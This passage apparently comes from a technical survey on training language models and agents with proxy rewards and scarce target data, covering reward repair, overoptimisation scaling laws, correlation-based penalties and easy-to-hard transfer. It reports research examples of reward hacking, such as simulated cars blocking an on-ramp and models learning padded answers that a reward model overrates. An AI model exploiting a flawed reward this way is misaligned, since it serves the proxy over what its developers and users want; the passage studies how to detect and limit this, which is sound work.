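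The 2024 paper contains no experiments and describes empirical evaluation as ongoing work. The later poster adds a synthetic example with inputs of five numbers and three possible answers. Its proxy divides the target's log-probabilities by 5 and rescales, so it ranks the answers correctly but with too little confidence. Where the target gives 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy gives about 49%, 31% and 20%. This is an easier case than the student doctor's because the proxy meets the conditions by construction and its ranking is always correct. It is not known how often real raters meet the conditions.

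### Correcting a few weights

Bastani had earlier used a similar idea in ordinary regression, where the shared structure is easier to see. A travel site wants to recommend hotels that customers will book, but it has far more data on clicks than on bookings. Two linear models give each feature of a hotel a weight:

predicted clicks = x · β_proxy

predicted bookings = x · β_target

On data from the travel site Expedia, the two sets of weights were very similar except for the weight on price. Customers browse expensive hotels they are unlikely to book. The difference between the weights is therefore *sparse*, meaning almost all its entries are close to zero, although neither model is sparse by itself.

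Bastani's method first estimates β_proxy from the clicks. It then fits the difference, Δ, to the scarce bookings by minimising

average of (y − x · (β_proxy + Δ))² + λ · Σ |Δ_j|

where y is the observed outcome. The second term, a penalty known as the LASSO, makes every correction costly and sets most of them to exactly zero. A weight moves away from its click-based value only if the bookings provide enough evidence, and the analyst does not have to know in advance which weights will move.

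Unless the difference between the proxy and target models is assumed to be sparse, estimating it can take more target data than estimating the target model from scratch. If the difference is sparse and proxy data is plentiful, the target data required grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 then roughly doubles the bookings data needed, whereas a model fitted to bookings alone would need about 100 times as much as before.

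Bastani also tested the method on a small hospital that borrows a diabetes risk model from a larger one. The hospitals differed in how readily staff recorded obesity in patients of similar build, and in how often doctors asked patients to fast for a blood test. Predictions improved significantly in both the hotel and hospital cases. Analysts could also see from the fitted differences where the proxy had been misleading, though an adapter inside a language model is much harder to interpret.

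Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that the reward itself depends on few features. Using this assumption reduced the number of preference comparisons needed in experiments that included language-model alignment data. It is a stronger assumption than Bastani's, because a reward can depend on hundreds of features and still differ from its proxy in only two.

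### Taking the direction from the target

The method of Woodworth and colleagues uses the target throughout training. It requires the developer to compute an occasional gradient of the target loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers that loss fastest. Each round takes one noisy target gradient g at the current weights w_k, then chooses new weights w that approximately minimise

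L_proxy(w) + (g − ∇L_proxy(w_k)) · (w − w_k) + ‖w − w_k‖² / (2η)

The middle term replaces the proxy's slope at the current weights with the target's slope. The last term keeps the new weights near the old ones, and a larger η lets them move further. Finding the minimum may take many steps, but those steps use only the proxy.

Suppose the target loss is (w − 3)² and the proxy loss is (w − 1)². Minimising the proxy alone gives w = 1, but the target's minimum is at w = 3. At the starting point w = 0, the target's slope is −6 and the proxy's is −2, so the correction adds −4w to the proxy loss. The last term can be made negligible here, so the method effectively minimises (w − 1)² − 4w, whose minimum is at w = 3. A single target gradient is enough because the two losses have the same curvature.

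Woodworth and colleagues therefore don't require the proxy and target to have similar minima. They require the second derivatives to differ by at most some number δ. If the target loss is convex, the number of target gradients needed to come within ε of its minimum is at most proportional to

δB²/ε + σ²B²/ε²

where B is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and σ² is the variance of the noise in the target gradients. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes one small step per target gradient, has a similar bound with the target's own maximum curvature H in place of δ.

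The proxy reduces only the first term, so it helps most when the target gradients are accurate. For example, if B = 1, ε = 0.01, H = 100 and δ = 1, and we ignore the constant factor, the bound falls from 10,100 gradients to 200 when σ² = 0.01, but only from 20,000 to 10,100 when σ² = 1.

For some problems, a suitable proxy is easy to construct. In least-squares and logistic regression, the curvature depends on the inputs and not on their labels, so a developer can build a proxy with δ = 0 from unlabelled data. The theory applies less directly to language models, because their training losses are not convex. Woodworth and colleagues include a non-convex problem in their experiments but offer only a preliminary analysis of it.

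### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

Sometimes the proxy is a formula, and the target data are people's judgements of the behaviour it produces. Designers usually train an agent, notice what went wrong, edit the formula and try again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this loop. They keep the original reward and learn a correction g for each transition from a state s to a state s′ through an action a:

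r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that initially outputs zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the repaired reward. People then compare one complete attempt by this policy with one by a *reference policy*, an existing way of doing the task that need not be good, and say which they prefer. The method refits g to all the comparisons so far.

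Such comparisons leave the correction ambiguous. Suppose a traffic controller's proxy reward is 10 for a plan that blocks a motorway on-ramp and 6 for ordinary driving, and a person prefers ordinary driving. Either subtracting 5 from the blockade's reward or adding 5 to ordinary driving's would fix the ranking, but the addition would also reward any mistakes the ordinary drivers made. The method therefore adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. When the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, the method penalises corrections to either attempt. When the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, it penalises corrections to the preferred attempt, which makes it easier to fix the ranking by lowering the other attempt's reward. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so later comparisons can override them.

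Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known flaws in their rewards.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Behaviour after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment that harms the patient |
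| Controlling autonomous cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that others cannot join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at the sprinkler | The agent never waters all the tomatoes |

The repaired reward matched or outperformed every alternative on all four tasks within the available number of comparisons. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and keeping the policy close to the reference. After two updates, the repaired reward was clearly ahead on every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. Policies trained on it also outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks.

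Another baseline, residual reward modelling, learns the same kind of additive correction but uses the ordinary preference loss and compares attempts whose learned reward is most uncertain. It often failed to find a good policy even after many comparisons. The repair method also became less stable when it used the ordinary loss instead of the new one, because the correction began to reward the reference policy's poor actions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on which comparisons the developer collects and where the correction can change the reward, as well as on starting from the proxy.

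The tests used three random seeds per task and preferences simulated from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry formula. Real people may judge long attempts less consistently. On the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so a repaired reward still needs a limit on how hard it is optimised.

The paper also bounds the *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds:

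regret ≤ C₁ · K · √T, up to logarithmic factors

K depends on the number of features in the reward and on limits to their size. Running 100 times as many rounds cuts the bound on the average shortfall per round to a tenth. The method compares its current policy with the reference unless another pair of policies would be more informative by more than a factor of C₁, in which case it compares that pair.

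This bound has little bearing on the experiments. It assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, and it applies to a version of the method that searches for informative pairs, which the tested version does not do. It also matches an earlier bound for learning a reward without a proxy, so it does not explain why repair needed fewer comparisons.

A separate theorem addresses the tested version and guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference. But the guarantee requires noise-free preferences that rank attempts by how much each action falls short of the best one, whereas the simulated preferences were noisy and ranked attempts by total reward.

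### Applying the idea, and recognising when it fails

All these methods rely on the difference between proxy and target being simpler than the target itself. A developer with both kinds of data can take the following steps.

1. Before paying for a large proxy dataset, ask some experts and some candidate raters to sort the same 50 prompts into groups that deserve the same answer. Raters who disagree with the experts about the answers may still be useful, but raters who overlook distinctions that matter to the experts probably won't be.
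2. Set aside part of the target data for evaluation.
3. Train on the proxy data, then freeze most of the model and fit a small correction to the remaining target data.
4. On the reserved data, compare the result with models trained on the proxy alone, the target alone and the pooled data.
5. Collect new expert comparisons on the corrected model's own answers and refit.

Several results would suggest that the shared structure is missing. If the proxy-trained model gives almost no probability to the experts' preferred answers, image inclusion has probably failed, and a small adapter cannot supply the missing answers. If a model trained only on target data keeps improving with more of it while the corrected model levels off, the correction is too simple for the real difference. In a linear model, another sign would be a fitted difference that spreads over more and more features. In reward repair,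 the sign would be new kinds of error appearing at about the same rate in each round of comparisons.

Scarce target data makes some of these signs hard to see. With 100 reserved comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another. A more efficient check is to find pairs of prompts that the proxy-trained model answers the same way, and have experts answer both. If the experts often give different advice within a pair, more expert data for the adapter will not help. The developer needs proxy raters who notice the difference, or enough target data to retrain the encoder.

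## Deciding how hard to optimise the proxy

A corrected proxy still has errors, and with enough training the model will learn to exploit them, as it did on the insulin task. Developers therefore limit how far the model moves from the base model, either by stopping training early or by penalising the distance. The safe limit depends on how closely the proxy follows the target and how much data they used to build it.

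### How the target rises and then falls

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had rarely measured it carefully, because each measurement needed many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

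They optimised the proxy with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers computed the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

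best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β brings the decline sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The formulas also show how much gain is lost by missing the peak. For best-of-n, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 9% of the peak gain, stopping at twice the ideal loses 17%, and stopping at four times the ideal loses all of it. For reinforcement learning, the losses at half and twice the ideal are about 5% and 8%, and the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the ideal. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less than overshooting by the same factor.

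Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a language model could be optimised further against them before its gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment included only these two sizes of language model.

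Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. It made training converge earlier, but at any KL divergence the gold score was the same as without the penalty. In their experiments, the penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score and later reached a higher gold peak.

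Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the target. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the target then rises half as much as the proxy, however hard the developer optimises, and never falls. A fall requires another cause, such as outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where length helps.

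One riddle from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model was therefore imperfect too, and the curves don't measure any mismatch between its labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their GPT-3 models could not do.

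Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve used to describe overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

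### What a correlation with the target guarantees

Fitted curves describe a proxy after someone has overoptimised it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead prove a minimum gain on the target that depends on how far the model has moved from the base policy. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the target over the states and actions that the base policy produces, though the two may disagree by any amount elsewhere.

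The theorem measures movement with two further ideas. A policy's *occupancy measure* μ is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, this is just the distribution of prompts and answers. The *chi-squared divergence* compares the occupancy measures of the tuned policy π and the base policy:

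χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

It is zero when the two policies are identical and very large when the tuned policy often does something the base policy almost never did.

Let J be a policy's average reward and σ the standard deviation of a reward over the base policy's behaviour. The theorem is

(J_target(π) − J_target(base)) / σ_target ≥ (1/r) · [ (J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(base)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

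The left side is the gain on the target, in standard deviations. The right side is the gain on the proxy minus a penalty for how far the tuned policy has moved from the base policy. The penalty is zero when the proxy and target are perfectly correlated, and it grows as the correlation weakens. The guarantee applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the tuned policy does.

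Suppose 49.5% of a base model's answers are short, 49.5% are thorough and 1% are padded with repetition. The reward model scores them 1, 3 and 4, but their true values are 1, 3 and 0. The correlation between the scores and the true values is about 0.92, which looks reassuring, and both have a standard deviation of 1.01.

If training moves the model wholly to thorough answers, the average proxy score rises from 2.02 to 3, or 0.966 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence is 1/0.495 − 1 = 1.02, with a square root of 1.010. The theorem therefore guarantees a target gain of at least

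(0.966 − 0.3846 × 1.010) / 0.923 = 0.63

standard deviations, where 0.3846 is √(1 − r²). The actual gain is 1.01.

If training makes the model give only padded answers, the proxy rises twice as much, by 1.951 standard deviations. But the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the bound becomes −2.03, so it does not guarantee that the target improves. The target actually falls by 1.95 standard deviations.

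Best-of-n passes through both stages, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a padded answer.

| Answers per batch | Chance that a padded answer wins | Average proxy score | Average target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.15 | 2.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.47 | 1.58 |
| 256 | 92% | 3.92 | 0.23 |

The correlation was 0.92 throughout because it describes only the base model. A developer cannot use it to decide where to stop without some measure of how far the model has moved from that base.

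### Turning the bound into a penalty

Leaving out constants, maximising the bound means maximising

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

In the example, λ is 0.39. Wholly thorough answers then score 3 − 0.39 × 1.01 = 2.61, and wholly padded ones score 4 − 0.39 × 9.95 = 0.12. A KL penalty of the same weight would give 2.73 and 2.20, a much narrower margin, because the KL divergences are only 0.70 and 4.61. When the tuned model produces an output far more often than the base model did, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself.

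The usual penalty compares the actions that the trained policy and the base policy take in the same state. In the glucose simulator, a policy can stay close to the base policy by this measure by giving only slightly less insulin each time, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures includes that drift. The two kinds of penalty are the same for single chatbot answers, but they differ for an agent that uses tools or holds long conversations.

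Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several settings. In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed and the target is to minimise total commuting time, so scores closer to zero are better. In preference training, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one provides the target score. The table gives the median target score over five runs.

| Training | Traffic control | Preference training |
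|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2,280 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57,380 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1,290 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states | −1,340 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −2,180 | – |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1,250 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1,150 | – |
| Target itself | −930 | – |

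Optimising either proxy without a penalty left the policy far worse than before training, but with any of the penalties it improved on the base policy. In traffic control, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the target, compared with 70% for the usual KL penalty on actions. The choice of penalty mattered less in preference training, where the two penalties' results differed by 0.13 and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Medians can also hide failed runs. With the KL penalty on states in traffic control, the standard deviation across runs was 22,600, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

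The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the target score, and these figures are for those strengths. A developer would need to measure the target to do the same. The researchers did not train on the target in preference training, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit the large reward model too.

### Planning for the worst target that fits

Many different targets could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. For any policy they derive this worst case exactly, which gives a tighter guarantee. With G for the proxy gain in standard deviations,

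target gain / σ_target ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This bound differs from the earlier one mainly in subtracting G². Some of the movement that chi-squared measures goes into raising the proxy, and the correlation already determines how that part affects the target. Only the remaining movement can cause harm that the proxy doesn't show. In the padded-answer example, the guarantee for moving to thorough answers rises from 0.63 to 0.78. For moving to padded answers, it becomes −1.95, which equals the actual loss.

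In preference training, the base policy scored 15.97 on the target. Laidlaw and colleagues' method raised this to 16.51 and the robust method to 16.32, so planning for the worst case reduced the gain on the target, but it improved the worst-case result from −1.84 to −0.10 standard deviations. In pandemic control, the robust method also improved the target score, from the base policy's −12.01 to −11.01, while Laidlaw and colleagues' method lowered it to −12.84.

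The robust objective accounts for only part of the difference. Both methods estimate how far the tuned policy has moved from the base policy using a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The original version trained this network too little, so the policy could drift without the full penalty into states that the base policy never visited, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the target could be. In traffic control, training the discriminator more halved the time spent in such states.

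Both methods also need a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng searched over a range of values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic control and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown. They suggest that a developer who can measure the target for some of the base policy's outputs could calculate the correlation on that sample and use the lower end of its confidence interval.

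### How much gain the data can support

Those guarantees apply to a proxy that has already been chosen. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much improvement a dataset of comparisons could support, whatever proxy a developer builds from it.

Their model starts with a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between answers from the pool and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. If the base policy chooses answers without regard to their rewards, the expected gain Δ satisfies

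Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the ceiling. The proof deals with them separately.

1. For any quantity f, the average of f under the tuned policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The base policy ignores rewards, so R is normally distributed under it and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
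2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so the expected gain from choosing one is zero. The policy therefore cannot beat Z, the gain from always picking the best suitable answer in the data, or zero if none is better than average. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

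With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.26σ, and 300,000 support at most 4.17σ. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the limit by only 84%. The paper also shows that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in line with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In the example, log(pM) is 1.8 for 600 comparisons and 8.0 for 300,000. As KL budgets, these correspond to roughly best-of-15 and best-of-8,000 sampling. Past this point the bound levels off but does not predict a fall. The model also leaves out systematic biases, such as the one towards padding, which more comparisons from the same raters would not remove.

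To test the predicted shape, the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold measure. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They repeated the test with the same answers reweighted towards high proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

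For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to the predicted form to tell them apart. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies were slightly worse, explaining about 95% to 96% of the variation. The evidence that peak gains grow very slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

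Each fit had two adjustable constants, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so the result may not apply to a developer who adds comparisons on the same prompts. A model supplied all the preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without updating a policy's weights. They propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

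### Setting a limit in practice

Before training, a developer can run a trial with best-of-n, which takes little compute. Suppose they generate 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, pick the answer with the highest proxy score from batches of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and score those 500 winners on the gold measure. With the reward model in the padded-answer example, the gold score would peak at a batch of 4, when the proxy score is about 2.9. The developer should record that proxy score rather than the KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning follow similar paths when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning may peak later, so 2.9 is the point to start measuring the gold score more often, though not necessarily to stop training.

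The rehearsal also applies gold measurements to the answers most likely to reveal a flaw. A random sample of 200 base answers has a 13% chance of containing no padded ones, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1 and the formula for λ would give no penalty. By contrast, 92% of the winners of batches of 256 are padded.

To set the penalty, a developer can estimate r from a random sample of base outputs and choose a value at the low end of the plausible range. If 200 measured answers give a correlation of 0.60, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.50 to 0.68. Using 0.50 gives a λ of 0.87 standard deviations of the proxy, compared with 0.80 when using 0.60. This is only a starting value, since Laidlaw and colleagues tried strengths down to a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation in preference training. In their experiments, an ordinary KL penalty did nearly as well as chi-squared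 for single answers. For agents that act over many steps, the penalty should cover the states they reach as well as their actions.

During training, the developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals and measure each on the target. Finding the exact peak is rarely worth the effort, because the fitted curves are flat around it. A clear fall in the target score between two saved copies is more informative, and it is usually best to return to the earlier one. Stopping early also helps when a strong model trains on weak labels, though partly for different reasons.

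If the target peaks too soon to be useful, extra data on the current model's answers often helps more than extra data on the base model's. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would more than double the gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. A developer who cannot retrain the reward model that often can still use a larger one, which had a smaller β in their experiments.

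Without measuring the target, a developer can know the proxy gain, the KL divergence and the number of comparisons, and can estimate chi-squared. Finding the correlation r, the target's standard deviation, the position of the peak and the constants α and β requires measuring the target. So does estimating p, an idealised quantity that nobody can observe directly and that a developer could at best infer from how the peak gain grows with more data.

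Even so, the robust bound allows one useful calculation without any gold measurements. Rearranging it shows that, when the proxy has improved, the target must have improved too if

r > √(1 − G²/χ²)

In the padded-answer example, moving to thorough answers is safe if the correlation r is above 0.29, but moving to padded answers would require r to be above 0.98. A developer who can't measure r can calculate this threshold during training and stop when it exceeds the highest correlation they could reasonably defend.

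## Training on tasks that can be checked to improve at tasks that cannot

A reward model makes mistakes when it scores the work the developer cares about. Scores on a checkable task are reliable, but they measure different work. Training a model to solve equations, for example, will improve its medical advice only if the two tasks have something in common.

### Practising on a related task first

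Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, added a stage to the usual training of a language model:

1. Pretrain the model on unlabelled text.
2. Fine-tune it on an intermediate task with plenty of labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the target task, which may have few.

Because the last stage uses target labels, the method can show whether training on a proxy task can prepare a model for the target task, but not whether it can replace training on the target task.

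One intermediate task, MNLI, contains 393,000 pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether one follows from the other. RTE, a target task, is much the same but has only 2,500 training examples. Training the model BERT on MNLI before RTE raised its RTE accuracy from 70.0% to 83.4%. But starting with MNLI lowered its score from 62.1 to 59.8 on a different target task, judging whether sentences are grammatical.

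Another intermediate task was to spot sentences in which some words had swapped places. Training on it lowered BERT's grammar score to 52.4, even though the task seems like good practice for judging grammar, and lowered its average over nine tasks from 80.8 to 77.4. The same training raised the average of another model, GPT, from 75.4 to 76.6. Phang and colleagues suggest that GPT benefited from practice at classification, which BERT's pretraining already included. A gain from an intermediate task may therefore come from learning the form of the answer rather than a skill the tasks share.

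*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested 110 pairs of intermediate and target tasks on a stronger model, RoBERTa. Without an intermediate task, the model averaged 78.2 over ten target tasks. The table gives the average change from that score.

| Intermediate task | What the model does | Training examples | Average change |
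|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Infers causes and effects in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Picks the most plausible continuation | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answers questions that need everyday knowledge | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| MNLI | Decides whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | +0.7 |
| QQP | Decides whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | Answers questions about social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
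| CCG | Tags each word with its grammatical category | 38,015 | −9.9 |

The size of the dataset had no consistent effect. Training on tasks that required inference usually helped, but SocialIQA greatly reduced performance, which Pruksachatkun and colleagues call surprising because it resembles Cosmos QA. Some of the losses came from runs in which training failed and the model did no better than chance. Gains were also smaller for a model with less room to improve. Training on MNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE by only 3.1 points, from 83.5%, compared with 13.4 points for BERT.

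### Training on easy problems to solve hard ones

If nobody can label the hard problems, a developer can train on easier ones with reliable labels. Hase and colleagues found that this recovered between 70% and 100% of the improvement available from training on hard problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including by school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama-2-70B. The training was light, often only about ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, and otherwise fitting the model to 160 examples.

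Training on easy data recovered less of the gap when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions was larger. On college science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade science examples recovered 57%. But when hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, Hase and colleagues often got better results on hard questions by spending the same budget on easy data. On one dataset, easy data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

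Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, proposed transferring the ability to judge solutions instead of the ability to write them. Judging is often easier, so a reward model trained on easy problems might still recognise a good solution to a hard one. They used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5:

1. Fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3.
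2. Train a reward model to judge each step of solutions at those levels.
3. Have the first model attempt problems from all five levels, and use reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. For levels 4 and 5, the training uses no correct answers.

In the most successful run, accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for a model fine-tuned on solutions from all five levels. But the reported percentages, converted to numbers of problems, show that almost all the improvement was on easy ones.

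| Test problems | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 (238 problems) | 105 | 128 |
| Levels 4–5 (262 problems) | 39 | 42 |

Solving three more hard problems is weak evidence of transfer, because other changes to the training made a bigger difference. Using a different set of training solutions raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39, and replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm with a version of direct preference optimisation lowered it from 39 to 28. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, so some answers to hard problems did influence the result.

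The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. In a programming experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a reward model only on introductory problems. On 300 harder interview problems, a single sampled program was fully correct 3.3% of the time, compared with 10.7% when the reward model chose the best of 16.

### Difficult for people or difficult for models

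Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Fitting the formula to all the results estimates both together. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1.

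Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. Gains were greatest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference grew, until some models did worse than before fine-tuning. This happened whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions, and the pattern was broadly the same for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On ARC, a set of school science questions that Hase and colleagues also used, fine-tuning on any group changed the results very little.

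Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for the models. For example, the group of ARC questions that were hardest for models included a third-grade question about a force pushing a ball in the direction it is already rolling. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of word problems, but −0.08 in a set of competition problems.

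This could explain much of the disagreement. If the questions people find easy include many that are hard for models, then training on them covers much of the range of difficulty for the model, so good results on questions people find hard are unsurprising. Kordi and colleagues also compared ten narrow groups, while the earlier studies split their data into two or three.

The definition of difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because one of Hase and colleagues' seven measures was also based on models' performance. The two studies also report different quantities. Suppose a model scores 60% untrained and 61% after training on either easy or hard questions. Training on easy questions then recovers 100% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained on hard questions, but the gain is only one point. Both studies' results on ARC could therefore be correct. Kordi and colleagues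 also started from models that already followed instructions, so there may have been less latent ability for light training to bring out.

These results also do not contradict what Sun and colleagues found about evaluators, because this study trained only models that answer questions. Its competition problems were all from level 5, so Sun and colleagues would have called even its easiest group hard.

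How difficult a problem is for humans determines whether it has a reliable label, but its difficulty for models seems to be a better guide to whether training will carry over. Estimating that difficulty with the Rasch model requires knowing which answers were correct, so the method doesn't work for problems that no one can solve. A developer can still divide the problems with known answers into ten groups by difficulty, train on the easiest few groups, and measure how quickly the gain shrinks as the problems get harder.

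### From mathematics to other subjects

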